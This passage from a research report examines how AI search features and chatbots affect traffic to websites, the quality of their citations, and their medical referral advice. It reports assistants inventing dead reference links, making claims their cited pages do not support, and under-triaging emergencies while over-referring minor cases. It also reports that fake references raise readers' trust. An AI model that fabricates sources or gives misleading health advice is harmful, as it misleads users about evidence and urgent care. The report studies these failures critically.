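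| October | 33,100,739 | 400,271 | 1.21% |
| November | 39,500,144 | 301,783 | 0.76% |

In October, the clients' impressions doubled while clicks stayed near 400,000, so the click-through rate halved. In November, clicks fell by a quarter. Over the two months the rate fell by 70%, but it would have fallen by only 24% if impressions had stayed at September's level.

Seer suggests that its clients may have earned citations on more queries. However, it labelled each query by whether a summary appeared and cited the client in its most recent check, then applied that label to every earlier month. If it did so here, the group contained the same queries throughout, so people must have searched for them more often, or Google must have shown the clients' pages on more of those searches.

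Seer's results have also differed between editions because the sample changed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the average click-through rate for searches with a summary in July 2025 was 0.57% in one edition and 1.8% in the next. The earlier edition, which used 3,119 informational queries, also found a 41% fall in clicks on searches without a summary, which UCLA Anderson Review cites as a sign of a wider decline. In the later and much larger sample, the click-through rate for searches without a summary rose from 2.8% to 3.2% during 2025.

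Even within one edition, the estimated effect can depend on how it is calculated. In the earlier edition, Seer Interactive reported that the click-through rate fell from 1.76% in June 2024 to 0.61% in September 2025 for queries with a summary, and from 2.74% to 1.62% for other queries. Ahrefs' method gives an expected rate of 1.04% for the first group and an effect of 41%. Comparing the falls in percentage points instead gives an effect of only about 5%, because the gap between the groups barely changed, from 0.98 points to 1.01. The first group already had a lower rate in June 2024, which suggests that Google tends to add summaries to searches that already led to few clicks. June 2024 is also an imperfect baseline because AI Overviews had launched in the United States a month earlier.

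### How both averages can rise while clicks fall

Seer's later edition reports a recovery in early 2026. Between December and February, the click-through rate rose from 1.3% to 2.4% on searches with a summary, and from 3.2% to 3.8% on searches without one. Total clicks may not have risen, though, if Google has changed which searches get a summary.

In an invented example, 1,000 searches are divided into three groups by how often people click. At first, only the 400 searches in the first group have a summary. Google then adds summaries to the middle group, and that group's click-through rate falls from 30% to 20%.

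| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 400 factual searches | 10%, with a summary | 10%, with a summary |
| 200 mixed searches | 30%, no summary | 20%, with a summary |
| 400 searches for a particular site | 50%, no summary | 50%, no summary |
| Average with a summary | 10% | 13.3% |
| Average without a summary | 43.3% | 50% |
| Total clicks | 300 | 280 |

Both averages rise, even though the middle group's click rate falls and no other group's rises. The middle group had the lowest click rate among searches without a summary, so removing it raises that average. Even after losing a third of its clicks, it has a higher rate than the factual searches, so adding it to the searches with a summary raises their average too.

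Google has changed which kinds of searches show an AI Overview. Semrush found that informational searches fell from 91.3% of searches with an AI Overview in January 2025 to 57.1% in October, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Searches for a particular website rose from 0.84% to 10.33%. People who search for a site by name usually intend to open it, so including more of these searches would raise the average click-through rate for searches with an AI Overview.

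Seer suggests a "selection effect" to explain why searches without a summary did better during 2025. But its labels are fixed, so queries can't move between groups within that edition. Changes in how often people make each query could still shift the averages. Keeping the same queries in each group, giving each query the same weight every month, and also reporting total clicks would rule out both problems.

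### Missing referrers and machine visitors

When visits from AI Mode and phone apps arrive without a referrer, analytics tools count them as direct traffic or "dark social", which means untraceable visits such as those from links in private messages. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that direct and dark social traffic grew in Chartbeat's data while traffic from Google fell. Some of the visits that seem to have disappeared may therefore have been counted as direct or dark social traffic.

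This can't account for most of the 40% fall. AI Mode handled 6.8% of searches in Similarweb's October 2026 data, and if those searches produced clicks at the rate in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, they would supply about 5% of Google's clicks. Hidden visits from chatbots are also unlikely to account for the rest. Axios reports that page views from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, but PPC Land puts them at 0.02% of publishers' traffic. If websites missed nine out of ten such visits, the true share would still be only 0.2%.

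Automated visits cause the opposite error. An AI agent that opens pages in an ordinary browser can trigger the same analytics code as a person, so a website may record a visit when nobody read the page. Bots can also inflate Google's own figures. In *November Click Spikes In Google Search Console Are Bot Traffic*, Haynes (2026) warned site owners in November that a sudden jump in their recorded clicks came from bots. If a site gains automated visits as fast as it loses human ones, its traffic will appear stable.

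### Pages crawled for each visitor sent

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, calculate the ratio of pages an AI company's crawlers request to visitors its products refer. If a crawler requests 10,000 pages and the company's assistant sends 20 recorded visitors, the ratio is 500 to 1. Both firms sell ways to control crawlers, so a high ratio helps their sales.

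A ratio like this can show a website owner that the server capacity a crawler uses outweighs the readers it brings. It is a seriously flawed measure of whether people go on to sources. If 30 more visitors came from the phone app without a referrer, the true ratio in the example would be 200 to 1. If the company crawled half as many pages, the recorded ratio would fall to 250 to 1 even though the number of readers stayed the same.

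Companies also crawl for different purposes. One may request a page once to train a model, another may return daily to update a search index, and an assistant may fetch a page when a user asks about it. Only the last kind of request corresponds to an answer someone is about to read. Even then, the ratio doesn't include the number of questions people asked, so it can't show how often an answer led to a visit.

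### Other reasons for the decline

Some publishers' losses began before Google's AI features. Business Insider lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. That period starts seven months before ChatGPT's release and two years before AI Overviews. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems, because fewer people have been visiting directly or searching for publications by name. Chatbots might have drawn some of those readers away, but summaries on Google's results page can't explain the drop in direct visits.

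His claim conflicts with the growth in direct traffic that Chartbeat found. The firms may have studied different sites, or visits without a referrer may have inflated Chartbeat's figure. A rising *share* of direct traffic wouldn't show which is right, because the share can rise just because search traffic falls. BuzzFeed reported that direct visits, internal links and its app supplied 63% of its traffic in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61%. A 3% fall in total traffic would produce that change even if visits from those three sources stayed the same.

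A steady search share can also mislead. Search supplied about 19% of traffic to 565 US and UK news sites in July 2025, little changed over several months, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. That share includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, so growth in Discover could hide losses from search. The share would also hold steady if visits from every source fell by the same proportion.

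A rough calculation suggests that AI Overviews could explain less than half of the 40% decline Chartbeat measured. Similarweb found them on 15% of US searches in summer 2025 and 43% a year later. If each one cut clicks by 40%, as in the experiment, and affected searches were otherwise typical, total clicks would have fallen by about 12% over the year. With Ahrefs' figure of 58%, the fall would be about 18%. At the experiment's rate, AI Overviews could account for the whole decline only if they had spread from none of the searches that lead to these publishers to all of them.

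The rest could come from AI Mode, people taking their questions to chatbots, changes in how Google ranks news sites, or less interest in the news. Referral totals can't show how much of the loss each of these caused.

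## Audits of the sources an assistant shows

Researchers can check what an AI answer offered its readers, including whether it linked to any website, which visitor counts can't show. They don't need to recruit anyone. They collect a large set of queries, have a program send them to the assistant, and save each answer with the sources it displays. Then they check whether each linked page loads, whether it supports the answer, and what kind of page it is. A link under a claim about swollen knees might lead to the clinical trial behind the claim (an original source), a news article about the trial (a secondary source), or a page owned by the assistant's company.

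No member of the public reads the answers collected in these audits, so they can't measure whether people go on to consult sources, experts or other people. A citation gives readers a source to visit, but it doesn't show that anyone visited it.

Audits are still useful because nobody can follow an absent or broken link, and following a wrong one does little good. They also help interpret click data. Pew found that people rarely click the cited sources. That could mean readers weren't curious or the links weren't worth opening, and an audit can at least test the links.

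### Missing and broken links

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries in 2024 and 2025, and then in 236 more. AI Overviews displayed references 92% of the time on most subjects but only 50% of the time on Covid. In spring 2026, Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews and found that all of them had at least one reference, with a median of eight. The two studies used different queries, so this doesn't prove that Google fixed the missing references.

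Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether chatbots' links work. They counted a link as dead if it returned an error or failed to load, then looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the address as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed. The table shows five of the ten systems they compared on one set of questions. "Deep research" is a mode in which the assistant searches repeatedly and writes a long report.

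| System | Links checked | Dead | Dead and probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

In a larger test of three models, 8.2% of 168,021 links were dead. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question, 8.5% of them dead, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11, 4.2% of them dead. A random link from GPT-5.1 was therefore twice as likely to be dead as one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though GPT-5.1's answers contained four times as many working links. On medical questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead.

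Rao and colleagues regard their count of invented links as conservative, partly because they didn't count pages that block automated visitors as dead. But they would count a real page as invented if the archive had never saved it, so the true rate could be lower. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. The problem also seems largely fixable. When the researchers gave three models a tool for checking their own links, confirmed dead links fell below 1%, although the tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses.

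### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the answer. To check for this, Xu and colleagues had an AI model split the AI Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
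| Conflicting information | 1.4% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% of claims that the researchers call unsupported (the rounded figures add up to slightly more). Because an AI Overview made about 13 claims on average, only 41.9% of Overviews had no unsupported claims. Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their disagreements, accepted 98.

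Two problems with the checking probably inflated the 11.0% figure. The researchers didn't retrieve pages from social media or YouTube, and about 60% of the contradicted or unmentioned claims came from AI Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. The program also wrongly marked some weather forecasts as unsupported, because the cited page had often changed by the time the program read it.

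The test was lenient in another respect, because it compared each claim with all the pages an AI Overview cited. A claim could pass even if the link beside it led to a page that didn't mention it. A reader might have to open several links to find the right one.

A claim can also be false even when a source supports it. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI Overview that named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that hadn't yet taken place. The Overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won.

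The sources an assistant shows may not be the ones it used to write the answer. In *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026) examined 180 ChatGPT responses whose underlying data listed both search results and cited sources. Only five of the 604 cited addresses were among the 1,481 search results. ChatGPT must have found the rest through searches missing from the data, or without searching. An audit can therefore establish whether a reader could check an answer against its links, but not where the answer came from.

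### How varied and credible the sources are

Auditors disagree about whether AI answers favour big websites. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most popular sites and less often to the rest. Grossman and colleagues, who ran 11,500 queries in December 2025, found the reverse for the first source listed, which came from a top-1,000 site for 40.0% of queries in AI Overviews and 52.7% in ordinary results. Across all the sources listed, the shares were nearly equal, at 36.5% in AI Overviews and 37.8% in ordinary results. In Xu and colleagues' data, the five most common sites supplied 20% of citations in AI Overviews but 47% of links on the first page of results.

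The teams used different queries and popularity rankings, which could explain some of the disagreement. Aral and colleagues' evidence is also less clear than their conclusion. Of the domains they collected from AI Overviews, 23.3% were outside the million most popular, compared with 21.2% of those from ordinary results. Their conclusion is the opposite of what these figures suggest, possibly because it is based on averages across queries and countries.

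The audits also disagree about credibility. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did. But they had ratings for only about a fifth of the domains, because their database covers media outlets, so the comparison mostly leaves out the websites of hospitals, shops and universities.

Xu and colleagues scored sources from 0 to 1 and got an average of 0.73 for those in AI Overviews and 0.61 for all the links on the first page. The first pages contained about 32 links each, half of them to social media and similar sites. When they counted only the top three results, which people are most likely to read, ordinary search scored slightly higher than AI Overviews, at 0.75 against 0.74. About 30% of the domains cited in AI Overviews weren't on the first page, so some AI Overviews link to sites that a searcher would otherwise have missed.

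A source can be popular and credible without being the original source. When Grossman and colleagues asked what individual American politicians were known for, AI Overviews cited government sites such as congress.gov less often than ordinary search results did, and newspapers and news agencies more often. A respected newspaper would score well in a credibility audit, but a reader who wants to see how a senator voted is better off with the official record.

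### Links that lead back to Google

Some citations lead to sites owned by the company that makes the assistant. *Is Google stealing your clicks in AI Mode?* (Deda, 2026) presents an analysis by SE Ranking, a search marketing firm, of 1.3 million citations in Google's AI Mode. Search Engine Land's *Google's AI Mode is citing Google more than any other site* reports that Google's own domain received 17.42% of them, more than the next six sites combined. Those six included YouTube, which Google also owns, so Google's total share was higher.

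Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Mode Cites Itself More Often, With More Organic Links* reports that many of these links open an ordinary page of Google results. Clicking one isn't a referral, although the person may then choose a website from the results. An audit that treats every citation as a link to a source would miss this difference.

The growth in these links is harder to judge. Search Engine Land compares the 17.42% with 5.7% in June 2025, but describes the earlier figure as a share of answers and the later one as a share of citations. If that wording is exact, the two aren't comparable, because an answer with one Google link among ten citations counts as a whole answer in the first measure but as only one citation out of ten in the second. For the same reason, SE Ranking's earlier finding that over 43% of US AI Overviews linked to Google, which Deda also mentions, doesn't mean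 that over 43% of the links in those overviews went to Google.

A link to a Google page can still lead someone to contact a business or an expert. Search Engine Land reported that, in data from the analytics firm Profound for April to June 2026, AI Mode shifted towards Google-hosted pages in local categories such as restaurants and healthcare. A runner who finds a physiotherapist's phone number on one of these pages can call the clinic without visiting its website. An audit that counted only outside links would miss this, even though the Google link might be the most useful one in the answer.

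### The same question, different sources

An assistant can cite different sources each time someone asks the same question. Mehri and colleagues measured this in July 2026 by sending ChatGPT each of 100 queries three times on each of 12 occasions over six days. They compared the lists of cited domains using the Jaccard index, which is the number of domains two lists share divided by the number of different domains in both lists together. If one answer cites domains A, B, C and D and another cites A, B, E and F, they share two of six domains, so the index is 0.33. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no shared domains score 0.

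Pairs of ChatGPT runs on the same occasion had an average overlap score of 0.304. For lists of equal length, this means slightly less than half of the domains in one answer also appeared in the other. Pairs of runs on different days scored only slightly lower, at 0.279. Most of the variation therefore came from chance differences between runs, not from changes over time in which domains ChatGPT tended to cite.

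Google's AI Overviews and ordinary search results are steadier than Gemini's. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice at the same time and compared the page addresses. The index was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

Mehri and colleagues also report 0.66 for AI Overviews, but their figure is the share of one run's addresses that reappeared in another run on the same day. If both lists are the same length, that corresponds to a Jaccard index of only about 0.50.

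Because of this variation, a single run can't show that an assistant has dropped a source. If ChatGPT cites a hospital's page in 60% of its answers to a question, the page will be missing from any one answer 40% of the time and from three in a row about 6% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, a page missing from three runs could still appear in as many as 63% of answers. Someone would need 29 runs without the page to conclude that ChatGPT cites it less than 10% of the time.

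Running a query once a day, even for months, doesn't distinguish change over time from random variation between runs. If a page appears on Monday and not on Tuesday, ChatGPT may have stopped using it, or Tuesday's run may have left it out by chance. Running the query at least twice on each occasion shows how much the answers vary by chance, and any further difference between days can then count as change.

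Mehri and colleagues found that 46% of the sites cited in a set of AI Overviews seemed to disappear from one round of checks to the next. They estimate that Google had actually stopped using only about 4%, but this estimate depends on a statistical model that they haven't finished reviewing.

All four researchers founded Elementera AI, which sells measurements of how often AI answers cite a brand, so they stand to gain if customers decide that cheap one-off checks are worthless. They also haven't released the raw answers. But the arithmetic is valid no matter who does it, and Grossman and colleagues independently found that sources vary between runs.

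### From 19% to 72% by changing the rule

Firms that help websites get cited often report a site's "visibility" as a single percentage. Mehri and colleagues show how much that percentage can depend on the counting rule. They followed 5,950 query-website pairs through 11 to 13 rounds of checks on Google's AI Overviews.

| Rule for counting a website as cited | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Cited in a given round, averaged over all rounds | 19% |
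| Cited in at least two rounds | 33% |
| Cited in at least one round | 72% |

All three figures come from the same answers. If an AI Overview cites a knee clinic in 2 of 12 rounds, the clinic's rate is 17% under the first rule, but it counts fully as cited under the other two. The third figure also tends to rise with every extra round, because a site needs to appear only once to count. A firm that checks every day will therefore report more "cited" websites than one that checks every month, even if Google hasn't changed how it treats them.

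The 19% is the best guide to what one person sees in a single search, while the 72% is closer to the range of websites that many people asking the same question might see between them. So comparing one firm's 19% with another's 72% would be meaningless.

Measured overlap also depends on whether auditors compare pages or whole websites. If an AI Overview cites one page of a hospital's website and the ordinary results list another, the two match only when compared by domain. Grossman and colleagues compared exact page addresses and got a Jaccard index of 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, implying that roughly 30% of the pages an AI Overview cited were also in those results. Xu and colleagues compared domains, using first pages of results with many more links, and found an overlap of 70%.

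### What references do to readers who don't open them

A link can affect readers even if they don't open it. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of US adults AI answers on nine topics, including vaccines and inflation. The whole experiment had 4,927 participants, and Li and Aral randomly chose whose AI answers included references. References increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented references had as much effect as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. Aral and colleagues cite this result as a reason to worry about errors in AI search.

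The effect was an average, and it was statistically clear for only three of the nine topics. The participants were rating answers to questions the researchers had chosen, and they might have checked the links more carefully if the answers had affected their own health or money. People who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, but the version without references had less to click on.

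If the result holds in everyday use, adding citations could make people more confident in an answer without sending many more of them to the sources. Someone who sees four links under advice to rest a swollen knee may assume the advice is well founded and not call a physiotherapist, even if two of the links are dead and the other two are about hips.

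## Tests of whether assistants direct people to professionals

Click logs can't show who follows advice to see a doctor, so researchers study the advice itself or ask people afterwards what they did. The simplest studies count certain phrases in the assistants' answers. In others, researchers judge whether the advice suits the case, which is closer to what matters but requires someone to decide who needed a doctor.

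### Disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common medical questions, each asked three times. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

The yearly averages depend heavily on which models they include. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022, and it gave disclaimers on 80.7% of mental health questions but only 0.3% of medication questions. The 2024 average was 7.5%, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had a rate of 57.2%. If 7.5% is a simple average of the nine models from that year, the other eight averaged about 1.3%, so most developers' models had almost stopped giving disclaimers.

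A disclaimer is also weak evidence of a referral, so the decline in disclaimers doesn't show that assistants send fewer people to doctors. Sharma and colleagues counted statements that the model isn't a medical professional or that its answer can't replace medical advice, but deliberately didn't count suggestions to consult a doctor. An answer that only told someone to call an ambulance would count as having no disclaimer, while one that said "I am an AI, not a doctor" and then recommended a herbal tea would count as having one. Disclaimers may still stop people from mistaking a fluent answer for a doctor's opinion, which is why the researchers want them back.

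### Missed and needless referrals

Counting referrals doesn't show whether an assistant refers the right people. Suppose 1,000 people describe a symptom to an assistant and 50 of them need a doctor. An assistant that always says "see a doctor" misses none of the 50 but needlessly refers the other 950. One that never says it is right 95% of the time but misses all 50. To tell a good assistant from either of these, researchers have to report missed referrals as a share of the 50 and needless referrals as a share of the 950.

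Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, report both missed and needless referrals. They turned medical dialogues and consultations into 500 cases in which a patient reveals information in stages, and tested 11 models at 269 of those stages. They counted a referral as missed if the patient needed professional care and the answer didn't recommend it. They counted a referral as needless if the answer recommended professional care when the patient could manage at home, or when the assistant should first have asked for more information. Each model answered once with no special instruction and once with an instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

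The table applies the error rates of two of these models to the invented 1,000 people.

| Assistant | Missed, of 50 | Needless, of 950 | Share of referrals that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refers | 0 | 950 | 5% |
| GPT-5.5, with the instruction | 3 | 541 | 8% |
| GPT-5.5, without it | 12 | 409 | 9% |
| Gemini Pro, with the instruction | 32 | 139 | 12% |
| Gemini Pro, without it | 39 | 62 | 15% |
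| Never refers | 50 | 0 | None made |

With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed nine fewer people but made about 130 more needless referrals, or roughly 15 for each person no longer missed. That many extra referrals are worthwhile if the missed condition is appendicitis, but not if it is a mild rash. The two rates count every miss equally, so they don't show whether the instruction was worth adding.

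The numbers in real use would probably differ, because professional care was needed at more than half of the stages in CARE-Bench and information was often deliberately left out of the cases. When the right step was to ask a question first, the models asked one only 33.5% of the time, even with the instruction. Many of the "needless" referrals were therefore premature, and some of those patients may have turned out to need a doctor.

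### Where the assistant sends people

A referral can also name the wrong kind of help. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most of them small, on 840 short messages written for the study and based on two standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety. The messages ranged from no symptom to a severe one. Another AI model recorded whether each reply referred the person to a mental health professional, another health professional or a helpline. Its judgements agreed closely with those of a team member trained in psychology.

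All eight models referred people much more often for a mild symptom than for none, but they differed in how they responded to more severe symptoms. Every model also made a referral when told "My energy levels have not changed much," which mentions no clear symptom.

When a message suggested suicidal thoughts, nearly every reply contained a referral. GPT-5 Mini always gave a helpline but rarely suggested a mental health professional, while three other models suggested a professional more often than a helpline. All four models would score nearly the same if any referral counted. The difference matters for regulation because New York and California have adopted policies that emphasise referrals as a safeguard.

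A distressed person may also miss a referral that a scorer finds by reading the whole reply. On average, the first helpline number appeared about two-thirds of the way through the reply. In replies from Google's Gemma 3 that included one, the number came after an average of 885 words.

When Benson and colleagues told the models to play a fictional character, referrals fell by more than half for most of them. A test that uses only plain messages could therefore greatly overestimate how often a role-playing chatbot directs people to help.

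### How HealthBench grades emergency advice

HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health answers, contains 5,000 conversations, each with grading criteria written by doctors. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthBench's section on emergency referrals, which has 482 conversations. In 453 of them, a majority of the doctors chose the same category.

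| Doctors' category | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Emergency | 139 |
| Emergency only under certain conditions | 180 |
| Not an emergency | 134 |

The middle category is useful because people often leave out the detail that determines whether they need emergency care. For these conversations, HealthBench accepts an answer that asks for the missing information or explains when emergency care would be needed. For example, someone who mentions only a headache might need to be told that a sudden, severe one would require emergency care.

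OpenAI's published scores don't show how well its models make these distinctions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives Astra 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, up from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores cover every kind of health conversation, and the card has no separate figure for emergency referrals. A model could score higher by explaining blood tests better, even if it sent fewer people with emergencies to hospital.

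OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the criteria. It also believes that HealthBench no longer distinguishes well between the best models, and recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, on which Astra scored 64.7. But that test covers tasks for clinicians, so it is poorly suited to measuring whether an assistant sends members of the public to a doctor.

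You et al. tested the emergency section separately by asking five models to sort the 453 conversations into the doctors' categories. The models classed zero to six of the 134 non-emergencies as emergencies, and recognised 62% to 86% of the conditional cases. These results are better than CARE-Bench would suggest, but the task was easier in one respect because the models only had to choose a label, whereas a patient has to find the recommendation in several paragraphs of advice.

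OpenAI also had doctors compare ChatGPT's answers with answers that other doctors had written without AI. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the reviewers found fewer missed warning signs or referrals in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in the doctor-written ones. The post gives no rate for needless referrals, so the result could mean that the model judges cases better than the doctors did or that it recommends care more readily.

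### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, researchers published a test of its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently someone needs care. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the team wrote 60 scenarios and had three doctors agree on the urgency of each. They presented each scenario in 16 variations, which changed details such as the patient's race or insurance, and collected 960 answers.

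ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the doctors had. It also over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that people could manage at home, a figure that Hua and colleagues cite but the press release omits. The paper's abstract, which appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, is easy to misread because it describes failures as concentrated in non-urgent cases "(35%)" and emergencies "(48%)". Those percentages must be the shares that ChatGPT Health got right, since each equals 100% minus the matching error rate, rounded.

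In the same test, the banner that directs people to a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they planned to harm themselves. A simple count of banners would not have shown this difference.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the data behind the 51.6%. Only four of the 60 scenarios were unambiguous emergencies, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each had 16 variations, which produced 64 answers in total. Of these, 33 under-triaged the emergency, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. The figure therefore mostly reflects two asthma scenarios and provides little evidence about heart attacks or strokes.

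The researchers then gave the original version of the four scenarios to six other models. They varied the wording of the patient's message and whether the model had to answer with one of four letters.

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | A letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
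| Rewritten as a patient might put it | A single letter | 21% |

In the free-text answers, every apparent miss was advice to be seen the same day. The test's scale offered only "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the AI judges chose the second. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers considered them safe and appropriate. In a separate experiment with a different asthma scenario, the format had the opposite effect. Three models always recommended emergency care in free text, but did so in at most 24% of answers when they had to pick a letter.

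The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in their region, so the reanalysis doesn't show that its advice was sound. Each format also produced new answers, so some of the difference may reflect a real change in the advice. ChatGPT Health did advise waiting in nearly every variation of one asthma scenario. The original three doctors thought this patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department at once, but the reviewing doctor doubted it, and changing the format can't resolve that disagreement.

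### Advice with an "if" in it

About 60% of the free-text answers in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test made urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. HealthBench accepts such advice when the case really is uncertain, but *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online consultations, counts "if it doesn't get better, then go" as no referral when the patient needs to be seen in person.

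Both rules are reasonable for the cases they cover. A patient with a meter can check their blood sugar in a minute and then act, but "if it doesn't get better" sets no deadline, so the patient may wait for days. A scorer who treats the two conditions alike will either penalise a sensible first question or reward a referral too vague to act on.

How strictly a test judges urgency can affect scores just as much. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tests triage for primary care in Nigeria. Under its lenient rule, a model fails only if it tells staff to treat an emergency on the spot instead of referring the patient. All three models scored 100%. Under the strict rule, which requires an immediate referral, Llama 3.1 8B scored 23%, because it had told 77 of 100 emergency patients to seek care within a day. An imaginary assistant that always says "refer now" gets the benchmark's worst possible mark for excessive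 escalation.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found few missed emergencies, even under a strict rule. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. In 97.1% of their 786 errors across all levels of urgency, they recommended care that was too urgent. They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting 19.6% of them right.

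Those results probably overstate how well the chatbots would spot emergencies in everyday use. Every message contained all the relevant facts, and the median length was 564 words, far more than most people would type while frightened. On the other hand, some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable, because when the researchers asked 50 clinicians to rate the same cases, any two clinicians agreed on the urgency only 63% of the time.

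### When fewer referrals are better

Fewer referrals can be an improvement. Someone with a cold who gets sound advice to rest loses nothing by staying home and leaves an appointment free for someone else. Hua and colleagues write that needless urgent referrals contribute to crowding in emergency departments, where delays can harm other patients. People who hear "see a doctor" after every question may also stop taking the advice seriously.

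Some people can't act on a referral. In a poll of US adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 19% of those who had asked AI about their health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford to see a provider. The share was 32% among those with household incomes below $40,000. Only telling such people to book an appointment may do less good than explaining, for example, how to treat a wound at home and which signs of infection to look for.

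The reply is that an assistant has only what the person has typed to go on. An answer that is sound for the symptoms described can be dangerous if the person left others out, and CARE-Bench found that models often respond without follow-up questions. The cost of care also doesn't make an illness less serious. A person with chest pain and no insurance still needs a doctor, so the assistant should help them find care they can get. A lower referral rate for poorer users would be alarming if they were just as ill.

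Both arguments are compatible with measuring missed and needless referrals separately. A total count of referrals falls both when fewer people with colds hear "see a doctor" and when the assistant becomes too reassuring. Separate rates distinguish the two cases, because the needless rate drops and the missed rate stays the same in the first, while the missed rate rises in the second.

### From good advice to a good decision

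Perfect scores on these tests wouldn't show that people make better decisions, because a person still has to describe the problem, find the recommendation in the answer and act on it. Hua and colleagues give the example of someone who told ChatGPT only that they felt dizzy. ChatGPT advised them to sit down and sip water, gave a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, and only at the end asked the questions needed to decide between the two.

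Losses at each step can add up. Suppose that an assistant with all the facts would refer 47 of the 50 people who need a doctor (94%). If 10 of those 47 leave out an important symptom and are reassured instead, and another 9 get the right advice but ignore it, only 28 of the 50 (56%) see a doctor.

A trial with people can measure that gap. Researchers give participants the same medical scenarios, let a randomly chosen group consult an assistant, and ask everyone where they would seek care. They then compare the assisted group's choices with the model's own answers and with the choices of people who had no assistant. The second comparison shows whether the assistant helped. If 32 of the 50 would have gone to a doctor without it, a result of 28 means it did harm, despite the model's 94%. Such a trial still measures what people say they would do about an imagined illness, which may differ from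 what they would do about a real one.

### What people say they did

Surveys cover real illnesses and real visits but rely on people's memories. KFF polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. West Health and Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*).

| What people reported | Among whom | Share |
|---|---|---|
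| Later saw a doctor or other provider | Used AI for physical health in the past year (KFF) | 58% |
| Later saw a mental health professional | Used AI for mental health in the past year (KFF) | 42% |
| Used AI for research before seeing a doctor | Used AI for health in the past 30 days (West Health-Gallup) | 59% |
| Skipped a visit because of what AI told them | Used AI for health in the past 30 days (West Health-Gallup) | 14% |

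Many of KFF's 58% may already have had an appointment, so the figure doesn't show how many people AI sent to a doctor. Among users, 41% said that a major reason for asking AI was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The other 42% may not have needed a doctor, for example if they asked about a sprained ankle or a vitamin. The estimate for mental health is based on only 234 people and has a margin of error of eight percentage points.

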